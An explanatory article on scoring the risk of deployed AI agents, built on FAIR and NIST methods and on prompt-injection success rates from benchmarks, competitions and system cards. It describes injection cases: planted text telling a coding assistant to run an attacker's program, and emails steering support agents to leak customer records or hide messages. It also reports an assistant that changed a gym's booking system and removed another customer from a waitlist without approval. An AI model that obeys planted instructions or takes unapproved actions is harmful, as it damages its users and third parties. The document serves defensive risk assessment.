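# Quantitative risk scoring for AI agent security: attack probability, blast radius and control effectiveness

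## What a risk score for an AI agent multiplies

A risk score for an AI agent is a numerical estimate of how much harm one deployed agent is likely to cause over a given period, usually a year. Organisations now connect language models to mailboxes, customer records and payment systems, and they want risk scores to help them decide which connections are acceptable. Many scores are calculated by multiplying the probability that an attack succeeds by the damage a compromised agent can do, then reducing the result to account for the controls around the agent.

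### Agents and the ways they cause loss

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or a command line. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, counts both the model and this "scaffolding" as parts of the agent system. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the system plans, selects a tool, runs it and updates its state until it meets the goal, runs out of budget or refuses. A tool's output, such as a web page or a customer's email, can become part of the model's input for the next round.

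In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up. An attacker has written in the project's description file that any AI should download and run a program from the attacker's site. The assistant may well do so, using whatever access its user gave it.

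*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. SQL injection let attackers slip database commands into web forms, and programmers fixed it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and a developer's instructions and a stranger's email are both just text. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. The impact of an injection is then the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He doubts that anyone will ever remove the flaw completely, so he advises organisations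 to reduce its likelihood and impact, and to drop the use case if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Loss can also occur without an attacker. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for working out what could go wrong in a particular agent deployment, models a developer who runs a booking platform and asks an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid". The command cancels every booking older than 90 days, including the paid ones, customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment software starts attempting refunds.

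That case is hypothetical, but in August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, commented on a real one that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant asked to book a gym class altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had approved neither action.

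### The factors and the formula

The likelihood side of the score is attempt frequency multiplied by attack success rate. Attempt frequency is how many attacks of a given kind reach the agent in a year. Attack success rate is the share of those attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. *RATION* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' access by measured risk, computes this rate as the fraction of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If every successful attack causes a loss, the product is loss event frequency, the number of attacks a year that end in loss.

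Blast radius is the set of systems, data and actions that a compromised or mistaken agent can reach before someone or something stops it. Loss magnitude is the damage from one loss event, in money or another stated unit. Blast radius limits the possible damage, so an agent that can read a million customer records has a large blast radius even if a typical incident exposes only a few hundred.

Control effectiveness is the fraction by which a control reduces loss event frequency or loss magnitude in actual operation. *Belief at Risk* (2026), a paper on measuring the model risk of agents, gives the example of a human approval step that cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, making the control 80% effective. The remaining 20% is residual risk, the risk left with the controls in place.

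Put together, these give the basic formula:

> Expected annual loss = attempt frequency × success rate without added controls × (1 − control effectiveness) × mean loss per event

Multiplying attempts per year, loss events per attempt, a unitless fraction and dollars per loss event gives dollars per year. Expected annual loss is therefore loss event frequency multiplied by mean loss magnitude, with the controls already counted. Blast radius has no separate term in this version and enters through the mean loss. The words "without added controls" prevent counting a defence twice, since a success rate from tests run with an email filter on already includes the filter's effect.

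Published scores divide the same kind of product into different factors. This approach predates AI agents, and much of its vocabulary comes from the general risk methods FAIR and NIST SP 800-30. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) stays close to the formula above, using yearly attack counts, success probabilities for the tactics an attack needs, and the damage from each successful attack. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the formula that banks use for loan losses, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the loan lost and the amount outstanding. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action, its severity and the blast radius. Their severity factor includes part of the effect of controls, because they scale it down by the chance that someone detects the harm in time and repairs it.

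A score can divide by a control term instead of multiplying by a factor for controls, with the same effect. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) multiplies five threat and damage factors and divides the result by a control term. This term is the probability of catastrophe under baseline conditions divided by the probability with the controls. A control that stops 75% of loss events gives a divisor of 4. For a simulated warehouse robot, the paper reports a divisor of 1.527, equivalent to an effectiveness of about 35%.

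### A support agent, with numbers

The following example and its figures are invented. A company runs a support agent that reads customer email, queries the customer database and sends email. An attacker posing as a customer sends an email with hidden instructions for the agent to look up other people's records and email them to an outside address. Van hamme and colleagues analyse almost the same attack, with the instructions in an attachment to a support email, and point out that it takes no technical skill beyond writing a convincing message.

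| Quantity | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt frequency | 40 a year | assumed |
| Success rate without added controls | 2% | assumed |
| Loss event frequency without added controls | 0.8 a year | 40 × 0.02 |
| Control effectiveness | 75% | assumed |
| Loss event frequency with controls | 0.2 a year | 0.8 × 0.25 |
| Mean loss per event | $200,000 | assumed |
| Expected annual loss | $40,000 | 0.2 × $200,000 |

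Without the controls, the expected loss would be $160,000 a year, so the controls remove $120,000 of it. The remaining $40,000 is a long-run average. At 0.2 loss events a year, the company loses an average of $200,000 about once every five years, and in most years it loses nothing. The table also uses exact values for its inputs, although real inputs are always uncertain.

The table covers only attacks. If this agent could also write to the database, mistakes like the one with the unpaid bookings would need their own row, with opportunities for error instead of attempts and an error rate instead of a success rate.

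### Frequencies, scales and flaws

A frequency counts events over a period, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1. If loss events arrive independently and at a steady rate, a frequency of 0.2 a year means a chance of 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, of at least one in a given year. These two numbers are close enough that mixing them up makes little difference. But if attempts rise to 400 a year, the agent averages 2 loss events a year, while the chance of at least one is about 86%.

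A similar mistake is to use the probability of harm at one step of an agent's work as the probability for a whole session. Nagaraj and Lee write the probability of at least one harmful action in a session as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the probability at each step and T is the number of steps at which a harmful action is possible. Their illustrative values of 0.4% and 12 steps give about 4.7%, so using the per-step figure for the session would understate the likelihood almost twelvefold. With 24 steps, the probability is 9.2%, slightly less than double. The paper describes this growth as faster than proportional, but its formula makes it slightly slower.

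The type of scale matters just as much. An ordinal scale, such as low, moderate, high or 1 to 5, only ranks values. A ratio scale, such as dollars or events per year, has a true zero, so twice the number means twice the quantity. Van hamme and colleagues rate likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high and look the pair up in a matrix whose cells run from very low (1) to very high (9). In their case study, the theft of customer data scores 9 in the default system and 3 after the developer adds two controls. The drop means that the controls helped, but not that they removed two thirds of the risk, because 9 and 3 are positions in a ranking.

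Karim and colleagues report a residual-risk score of 2,563,283 for their warehouse robot, but they warn that their scores are not calibrated to money or physical loss and serve only for comparison.

A severity score rates a weakness by itself, for instance how easily hidden text in an email can redirect a given model, while a deployment's risk depends on what the redirected model is connected to. People also confuse these two. In the customer-data scenario of Van hamme and colleagues, the likelihood of a successful injection stays high throughout because the agent's job is to read customers' email. The developer first runs the agent's commands in a container with no network access. The risk stays at 9, since the agent can still send the records by email or hide them in an image link that the developer's chat program opens automatically. It falls to 3 only when the developer restricts who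 may receive the agent's email and also strips encoded data from links in its replies. A severity score for the injection flaw would have been the same in every configuration.

### What organisations use the scores for

Ranking agents is the least demanding use of a risk score. A security team with fifty agents and time to review ten needs to know which ten to review, and an ordinal scale can be enough for that. Nagaraj and Lee propose that banks keep a register of agents, tiered by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius, and that each agent's tier determine how much containment it must have.

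To approve a deployment, an organisation needs a threshold for acceptable risk as well as a ranking of risks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that follows this advice still has to decide what counts as low risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves that judgement to the deploying organisation, which may accept a higher failure rate and fewer controls where the possible harm is minor. The decision can also come up while the agent is running. Under *RATION*, a tool call that breaks the risk policy can go to the user for confirmation.

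Expressing the score in money helps a team choose between controls. Suppose a vendor offers the company in the example another control that would stop half of the remaining loss events. It would reduce expected loss by $20,000 a year, which the company can compare with the control's price and the staff time it requires. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) lists reducing the risk as only one option, alongside avoiding it, accepting it and transferring it to someone else.

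Transferring risk usually means buying insurance, and an insurer cannot set a premium from a rating such as "moderate". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) bases its pricing on severity × probability × usage, with usage ideally measured directly, for example by the number of calls to the model. According to the paper, probability is likely to be harder to estimate than severity. It proposes taking failure rates from simulated deployments of the particular system, partly because tables of past losses would average over very different agents and soon be out of date. For the support agent, the premium would include $40,000 a year for expected loss, plus anything the insurer adds for its expenses or for the chance of an unusually bad year.

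## What agent scores borrow from FAIR and NIST

The support agent's expected loss of $40,000 a year comes from a formula the US government published in the 1970s for its own computer centres. FAIR and NIST's risk guides grew out of similar reasoning, and people who score agents now borrow from both.

### Annual loss in the 1970s

The formula appears in the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), a handbook for federal agencies. The bureau, which later became NIST, told agencies to multiply each potential loss by the yearly probability of the threat that would cause it. The sum of these products was the "annual loss expectancy".

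In one of its examples, a power failure that causes a one-hour delay costs $3,000 and has a yearly probability of 0.75, while one that causes a full-day delay costs $260,000 and has a probability of 0.09. With two delays of intermediate length included, the expected loss is $38,860 a year, and the full-day delay accounts for 60% of it.

Power companies keep records of failures, but nobody had comparable records of fraud, and the bureau conceded that there was no easy way to estimate the probability of human acts. It still estimated the loss from an embezzler who tampers with three payment programs. Its first assumptions gave $155,000 a year, but it suggested that an analyst who thought the matter over might settle on $20,000, with nothing changed except the analyst's judgement. Anyone estimating how often strangers will attack an agent has to rely on judgement in much the same way.

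The guideline that people often cite for the formula, FIPS 65, came five years later. In this document, the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), the bureau turned the formula into a worksheet procedure, which it credited to Robert H. Courtney Jr. of IBM. A team rounds the damage from an event to a power of ten, from $10 to $100 million. It rounds the frequency to one of eight steps, from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. If i is the number of the impact step and f the number of the frequency step, then:

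> Annual loss exposure = 10^(f + i − 3) / 3

The support agent has 0.2 loss events a year at $200,000 each. On these scales that rounds to once in three years (f = 3) and $100,000 (i = 5), and the formula gives about $33,000, which is close enough to the unrounded $40,000. Without its controls, the agent has 0.8 loss events a year, which also rounds to once in three years, so the formula gives the same result even though the controls stop three quarters of the losses.

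The bureau accepted this coarseness. It told teams to leave existing safeguards out of the first estimate and to refine individual figures later, when they compared safeguards by cost. It also warned that savings from safeguards overlap. In its example, one safeguard saves $25,000 a year. A second would save $24,000 by itself but adds only $6,000 if the first is in place.

The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* still teaches the formula, under slightly different names. Annual loss is the "single loss expectancy" multiplied by the yearly rate of occurrence. The single loss expectancy is the value of an asset multiplied by an exposure factor, the percentage of that value that one incident destroys. An agent's blast radius limits this percentage.

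### The FAIR tree

FAIR, which stands for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, breaks frequency and damage down into smaller factors. Jack Jones created it, and two organisations now publish versions of it: The Open Group, a consortium that writes technology standards, and the FAIR Institute. The factors form a tree in The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*:

- Loss event frequency
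  - Threat event frequency, from contact frequency and probability of action
  - Vulnerability, from threat capability and resistance strength
- Loss magnitude
  - Primary loss
  - Secondary loss, from its own frequency and magnitude

Contact frequency is how often an attacker comes into contact with the asset, whether by chance, through some regular activity or on purpose. Probability of action is the chance that the attacker then acts against the asset. According to The Open Group, it depends on what attackers expect to gain, how much effort they expect to need and how likely they are to get caught. If 2,000 strangers a year write to the support agent and 2% of them plant instructions in their emails, multiplying the two gives a threat event frequency of 40 a year, which is the attempt frequency in the original example.

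A threat event does not have to be an attack. In the Open Group's example, a technician trips over a power cord in a data centre. The trip is the threat event, and it becomes a loss event only if the plug comes out.

In FAIR, vulnerability is the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. Most security staff use the word for a flaw in a system, so the FAIR meaning is easy to misread. The Open Group keeps "vulnerability" and accepts "susceptibility" as a synonym. Tucker reports in *FAIR Standards Update* that version 3.0 of the FAIR Institute's model uses "susceptibility" instead.

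An analyst can estimate this probability in two ways. If counts are available, it is the share of threat events that ended in loss. Otherwise, the analyst compares the attackers' capability with the strength of the controls, both as percentiles. For example, a password rule at the 80th percentile resists 80% of attackers. If the attackers resemble the general population of attackers, vulnerability is 20%. If most of them are around the 90th percentile, most will get in.

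Primary loss is the direct cost of an event, such as staff time, lost production and replacement of equipment. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as customers suing or a regulator imposing a fine. Its frequency is the percentage of primary losses that provoke such a reaction. The support agent's mean loss of $200,000 could consist of $80,000 in direct costs plus a 30% chance of a further $400,000 in claims and fines.

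Outsiders can react only to events they know about. The Open Group extends this idea by counting even a successful intrusion as only a threat event until someone detects it. An agent could therefore forward customer records to a criminal for months without adding to the loss event frequency, so a low frequency may mean only that nobody has looked for intrusions.

Controls change the other factors in the tree rather than forming a separate branch. A separate FAIR Institute standard, FAIR-CAM, describes how they change those factors.

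### From ranges to a loss distribution

FAIR analysts enter ranges instead of single values. In its companion standard on risk analysis, The Open Group asks for a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, with the range wide enough to contain the true value 90% of the time. Analysts can test a range by imagining a choice between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside it and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 in 90% of spins. If they prefer the wheel, the range is too narrow.

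A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of losses.

Ranges can change the answer considerably. Keep the support agent's control effectiveness at 75%, but allow a factor of four in either direction for everything else:

| Quantity | Single value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
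| Attempts a year | 40 | 10 to 160 |
| Success rate without added controls | 2% | 0.5% to 8% |
| Mean loss per event | $200,000 | $50,000 to $800,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $40,000 | about $3,600 to $440,000 |

The last row assumes that the inputs are independent and follow log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. Half of the results are still below $40,000, but the average is about $116,000 because a few draws combine many attempts with a high success rate and a large loss. A company that budgeted $40,000 based on the single values would set aside about a third of the average.

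The Open Group also warns that a result cannot be more precise than its inputs. With inputs this rough, "about $100,000" is a better description than $116,000.

### NIST's two editions

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), or SP 800-30 Revision 1, covers similar factors but lets assessors rate them by level. An assessor rates how likely someone is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to cause harm once started. A table combines these ratings into an overall likelihood. The assessor rates the impact separately, and another table combines likelihood and impact into a level of risk.

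In the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, a denial-of-service attack on a website illustrates how the NIST terms correspond to FAIR's. NIST's likelihood of initiation concerns the attacks themselves, and its likelihood of adverse impact is the chance that an attack takes the site down. The terms line up as follows:

| Term for agents | FAIR | SP 800-30 Revision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt frequency | Threat event frequency, in events a year | Likelihood of initiation, as a level |
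| Attack success rate | Vulnerability, from 0 to 1 | Likelihood of adverse impact, as a level |
| Loss event frequency | Loss event frequency, in events a year | Overall likelihood, as a level |
| Loss magnitude | Loss magnitude, in money | Impact, as a level |

The likelihood scale has five levels. Rolling Thunder Security's summary of the guide gives the top level, Very High, a score of 10 and describes it as an event that is almost certain to occur. This level doesn't distinguish frequent attacks from much more frequent ones. An agent that receives 40 injected emails a year and one that receives 4,000 both get a 10 for initiation, because each is almost certain to receive at least one. At the same success rate and mean loss, the second agent loses a hundred times as much.

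In its draft of the revision, NIST presented the scales as samples for organisations to adapt. That is sensible for a guide used by very different organisations, but two companies can both follow SP 800-30 and produce ratings that can't be compared. For example, a software vendor's "high" may not mean the same as that of the bank that buys the software.

The earlier edition, NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002), used a numeric matrix. NIST withdrew that edition in September 2012, when Revision 1 replaced it. Numbers from such a matrix have no unit, though they can look like the output of a FAIR analysis.

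Van hamme and colleagues based MATRA on SP 800-30, and their ratings for agents are levels too. In 2026, NIST issued a request for information on agent security, inviting public comment. Its AI Risk Management Framework explains how organisations should govern their use of AI, but the FAIR Institute notes that it does not assess individual agents as they run. Neither the request nor the framework produces a risk number for a particular deployment.

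### FAIR-AIR and the vendor agent

The FAIR Institute has its own procedure for AI, FAIR-AIR. Lebo, in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, designed it for generative AI in general, including employees' use of unapproved chatbots. It has five steps:

1. Establish the context in which the organisation uses AI.
2. Identify the risk scenarios.
3. Quantify them with FAIR.
4. Decide which risks to treat first, and how.
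5. Compare the options and make a decision.

Lebo's sample result for the third step is a 5% chance in the next year that employees leak sensitive data through a chatbot, at a cost of $5 million, which gives an expected loss of $250,000 a year. Tucker classes FAIR-AIR as a best practice for applying FAIR, so it is not a FAIR standard.

The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* adapts the steps to agents. The first step now covers the most valuable assets nearby and the agent's access to them. The second uses Meta's "Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrusted input, it has access to sensitive data or systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have a human or some other reliable check on its actions.

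The FAIR Institute says that an agent with all three properties and no such check has a vulnerability "approaching 1.0" for targeted prompt injection, but it cites no tests. If attacks on the support agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time instead of 2%, its expected loss would be almost fifty times as high, so an estimate this high needs evidence.

In another example, the institute multiplies 500,000 customer records by $150 each to get a loss of $75 million. This is the cost of losing every record the agent can reach, so it would be the right loss magnitude only if every incident exposed the whole database. The Open Group advises analysts against considering only the worst case.

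The institute's main case is an agent that manages vendor risk by scanning 500 vendors a day for security weaknesses, reading the company's internal records about them and emailing the vendors to request fixes. It has all three properties. The institute fears that a hallucination (a false statement the model makes up) or a prompt injection could lead the agent to send an important partner a message that reads like blackmail.

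It assumes one failure in 200 scans and calculates 2.5 bad emails a week. At 500 scans a day, however, one failure in 200 is 2.5 bad emails a day. The institute puts the direct cost of an incident at $50,000 to $250,000, and the total at $6 million to $12 million a year. The inputs give different totals:

| Failure rate | Bad emails a year | Annual loss at $50,000 each | Annual loss at $250,000 each |
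|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 a week, as published | 130 | $6.5 million | $32.5 million |
| 2.5 a day, 260 working days | 650 | $32.5 million | $162.5 million |
| 2.5 a day, every day | about 912 | $45.6 million | $228 million |

The published weekly rate roughly reproduces the lower end of the institute's range but gives an upper end that is nearly three times too high. With the corrected rate, even the lowest estimate is far above $12 million. The table also leaves out secondary losses, which the institute says could total millions.

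More basically, these totals are implausible because the calculation assumes that every failure costs at least $50,000. Many false statements about a vendor's website would lead only to an annoyed reply and a correction. The calculation needs one more factor, the share of bad emails that cause a serious loss, which the institute doesn't estimate. With 912 bad emails a year, that share would have to be between 5% and 26% to produce a total of $12 million, depending on the cost of each incident.

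The institute also calls the number of bad emails the threat event frequency, although that number already includes the one-in-200 failure rate, which belongs under vulnerability in FAIR. An analyst who took the label literally and multiplied by vulnerability would count the failure rate twice.

The proposed controls are reasonable. The agent would write its emails in a fresh session with no access to the untrusted web data. Filters and another model would check the text, and a person would have to press "send". The institute says these measures would cost $80,000 and reduce the annual loss from $12 million to less than $50,000. It describes this as a return of nearly 150 to 1, which is arithmetically correct.

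But the institute asserts the $50,000 without reporting any test of the controls or record of their use. To reach that figure, the controls would have to remove more than 99.5% of the loss. If they were only 80% effective, like the approval step in *Belief at Risk*, the remaining loss would be $2.4 million. The reviewer might also face hundreds of drafts a day, most of them fine, and it would be hard to keep checking them carefully for a whole year.

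The institute's other case is a marketing agent that ranks customers in an internal database. The agent reads no untrusted input and sends nothing outside, so the remaining danger is an employee who uses it to extract data. The institute estimates the damage at $200,000 and says that masking customers' names would reduce the annual loss to a negligible level. But the institute doesn't estimate how often such misuse would happen, so the $200,000 is the cost of one event, and the case gives no figure for the annual loss before masking.

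### What fits agents and what does not

FAIR's counting method for vulnerability works well for agents because testers already measure attack success rates this way. However, the result applies only to the kind of attack tested. The Open Group makes the same point about ordinary software, noting that an antivirus program does not make a payment system safer from employee fraud. Similarly, the success rate of hidden text in emails is of little use for predicting how often instructions on a web page will succeed.

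The loss side also needs little change. If customer records leak, the customers will want compensation and a regulator may fine the company, whether an employee or an agent sent the records out.

Comparing an attacker's capability with a control's resistance is much harder. The Open Group admits that security controls have no scale of force like the one used to rate a rope's strength, so analysts rank attackers by skill, resources and time. In a prompt injection like the one Van hamme and colleagues analyse, the attacker needs only a persuasive email. An ordinary customer's complaint could succeed where an expert's elaborate attempt fails, and it is unclear which percentile either person belongs in.

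A fixed threshold also poorly describes a language model, which can respond differently to the same text on different occasions. If capability either exceeds resistance or does not, an attacker who fails once with a given method should keep failing, but with a language model the same method may work later. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier*, on AI from outside vendors, calls the accidental version of this "stochastic failure", meaning errors that occur sporadically where traditional software would fail predictably. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who sends the email 35 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Analysts can represent this in FAIR by counting each email as a threat event, but they then need the number of attempts rather than the number of attackers.

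Contact also works differently for agents. Attackers usually have to find a system before they can attack it, but an agent that browses the web may find the attacker's page by itself. An agent that reads 5,000 pages a day will come across more planted instructions than one that reads 50, so it makes sense for the FAIR Institute to begin its frequency estimate with how often an agent acts. But this number measures contact at best. Most customers who write to a support agent don't intend to attack it, so the analyst still has to estimate the share who do.

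Part of the FAIR tree doesn't help with mistakes that involve no attacker. FAIR's "threat agent" can be anything capable of causing harm, so an AI agent qualifies when it cancels the wrong bookings. However, expected gain, effort and fear of getting caught do not explain why a model leaves a condition out of a database command. The Open Group lets analysts enter estimates at any level of the tree, so for these errors they can skip contact and action, and count how often the agent issues a wrong command and how many of those commands cause a loss.

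## Attack probability: attempts, success rates and paths

The support agent's loss event frequency starts from two numbers, 40 attempts a year and a 2% success rate. Testers can measure the success rate by attacking a copy of the agent and counting how often they succeed. No benchmark measures attempt frequency, because it depends on how many outsiders will try to attack this company's agent next year.

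In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The paper warns against reading its results as real-world attack frequencies, because the competitors were invited to attack and offered money. A company has to estimate those frequencies from other evidence, such as its own logs and incident records.

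The two numbers must also use the same definition of an attempt. In most tests, an attempt begins when the agent reads the planted text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the developer's report on how it tested the model, describes browser tests selected so that the agent always sees the attack. If attackers send the support agent 80 emails a year and a spam filter deletes half of them, the agent faces 40 attempts by this definition. The company can count the filter's effect here or among the controls, but not both. A single planted text can also produce many attempts, since every agent that reads the same public web page is exposed to it.

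### How testers produce a success rate

AgentDojo, a set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich, has a typical design. It simulates four settings, including an office and a bank, and gives the agent tools for each. Every test pairs an ordinary task from the user with a malicious task, whose instructions are hidden in data the agent comes across while working on the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent completes the malicious task.

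Each scenario in the competition began with a conversation already under way, and the competitor could fill one gap, such as the body of an email. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent messages. The competitor controls a marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program looked for the harmful action in the agent's tool calls, and a second judge scored whether the agent's reply hid what had happened. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the second check, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. If customer records leak, the company has a loss whether or not the agent mentions it in its reply. For that company, 16% would be the better figure, and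 using it instead of 8.5% would nearly double the estimated expected loss.

The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Competitors could try an attack, look at the response and submit it for a verdict only if it seemed to have worked. The 271,588 attempts led to 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the overall rate is 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues use the rate per attempt. But an attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the agent may send only the emails that worked in rehearsal, and the rate per submission may then be closer to what the company experiences.

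### One model, several success rates

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, at 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model and ran them against every model. Of these, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for single attempts on a separate benchmark of very strong attacks, built by Gray Swan, the security firm that also ran the competition. The model's rate varies more than ninefold across the three tests, mainly because of how the testers chose the attacks.

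The success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. Across all models in the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% on coding agents. The gap can be much larger for a single model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 followed planted instructions in 0.45% of attempts in coding tests and 29.7% in browser tests, both without extra safeguards. A company that used the coding rate for a browser agent could underestimate the success rate by a factor of 66. The gap isn't due only to the tools, because different attackers wrote the two sets of attacks.

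Letting a model write out its reasoning before it acts, a setting called "thinking", can raise or lower the attack success rate. With thinking on, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in Anthropic's coding tests but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in its browser tests.

An ordinary margin of error does not include any of this variation. For tool-calling agents, Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the attack success rate. The interval is narrow because the competition had so many attempts, and it covers only chance variation within that competition. Attackers with different ideas could get a rate well outside it.

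### NIST's tests with new attacks

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was then among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

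CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office setting and measured success on tasks they had held back, so the attacks could not be fitted to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three settings the team had not used to develop them.

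The model is now two years old, so the 81% rate is no guide to current models. The comparison is still useful because the rate rose more than sevenfold on the same model. A low rate against published attacks may mean only that the developer has addressed those attacks. The later competition also let people tailor attacks to the models, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

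In another test, CAISI tried each attack 25 times instead of once across five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked. The average must have combined cases in which the attack worked easily with others in which it hardly ever worked.

The five tasks also differed greatly in harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI recommends looking at the success rate for each task as well as the average. For the support agent, the relevant rate is how often attacks get it to look up other customers' records and email them out. The success rate for sending a harmless email would be poor evidence of that.

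### Repeated tries in the 2026 system cards

Developers now publish attack success rates over several attempts. Anthropic used a Gray Swan benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. The last column below shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed if the attempts were independent and each had the single-attempt success rate.

| Model | 1 try | 15 tries, as published | 15 tries, if independent |
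|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The published figures in every row are lower than independent tries would give, and the gap grows with more tries. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder reports 63% after 100 tries, whereas independent tries with a 4.7% chance of success each would give 99%.

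In Anthropic's computer-use tests, an automated attacker that learns from earlier results made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with thinking on, it succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800. All 15 successes were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had carried the same 0.54% chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios.

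The average of 0.54% across the 14 scenarios may be reasonable for an insurer that covers many different deployments. But a single company's deployment resembles one scenario, and the company usually doesn't know which one, so the average may be far too high or far too low for it.

Rates also go out of date quickly. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In computer use without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In coding tests, none of 200 attempts succeeded. By July, Opus 5 was at 0.54% per attempt in computer use. Anyone who scored an agent in February and has since changed the model needs a new success rate.

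Success rates are harder to compare between developers than between model versions. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) gives a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figure for Sol is 20.0%. Both companies used Gray Swan's benchmark, but OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. Comparing Astra's 8.5% with the 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 would therefore be misleading. Of the two, only the Opus 5 figure could serve as a success rate without added controls in the formula for expected annual loss.

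Test conditions usually favour the attacker. Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Anthropic adds that real attackers rarely know the deployment in such detail and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. But the bound applies only to the attacks people tried, and CAISI raised its success rate from 11% to 81% by trying new ones.

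### Forty emails to the support agent

With the support agent's controls in place, each attack attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. If the 40 attempts a year are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%.

Now suppose that all 40 emails use the same trick, which either works on this agent every time or never works. If there is a 0.5% chance that it works, the chance of at least one success in the year is also 0.5%, however many emails arrive. Other cases fall in between:

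| How the 40 emails are related | Chance of at least one success | Average successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 18.2% | 0.2 |
| Eight tricks, five emails each; each trick always or never works | 3.9% | 0.2 |
| One trick, with a 1% chance of being one that works half the time | 1.0% | 0.2 |
| One trick that always or never works | 0.5% | 0.2 |

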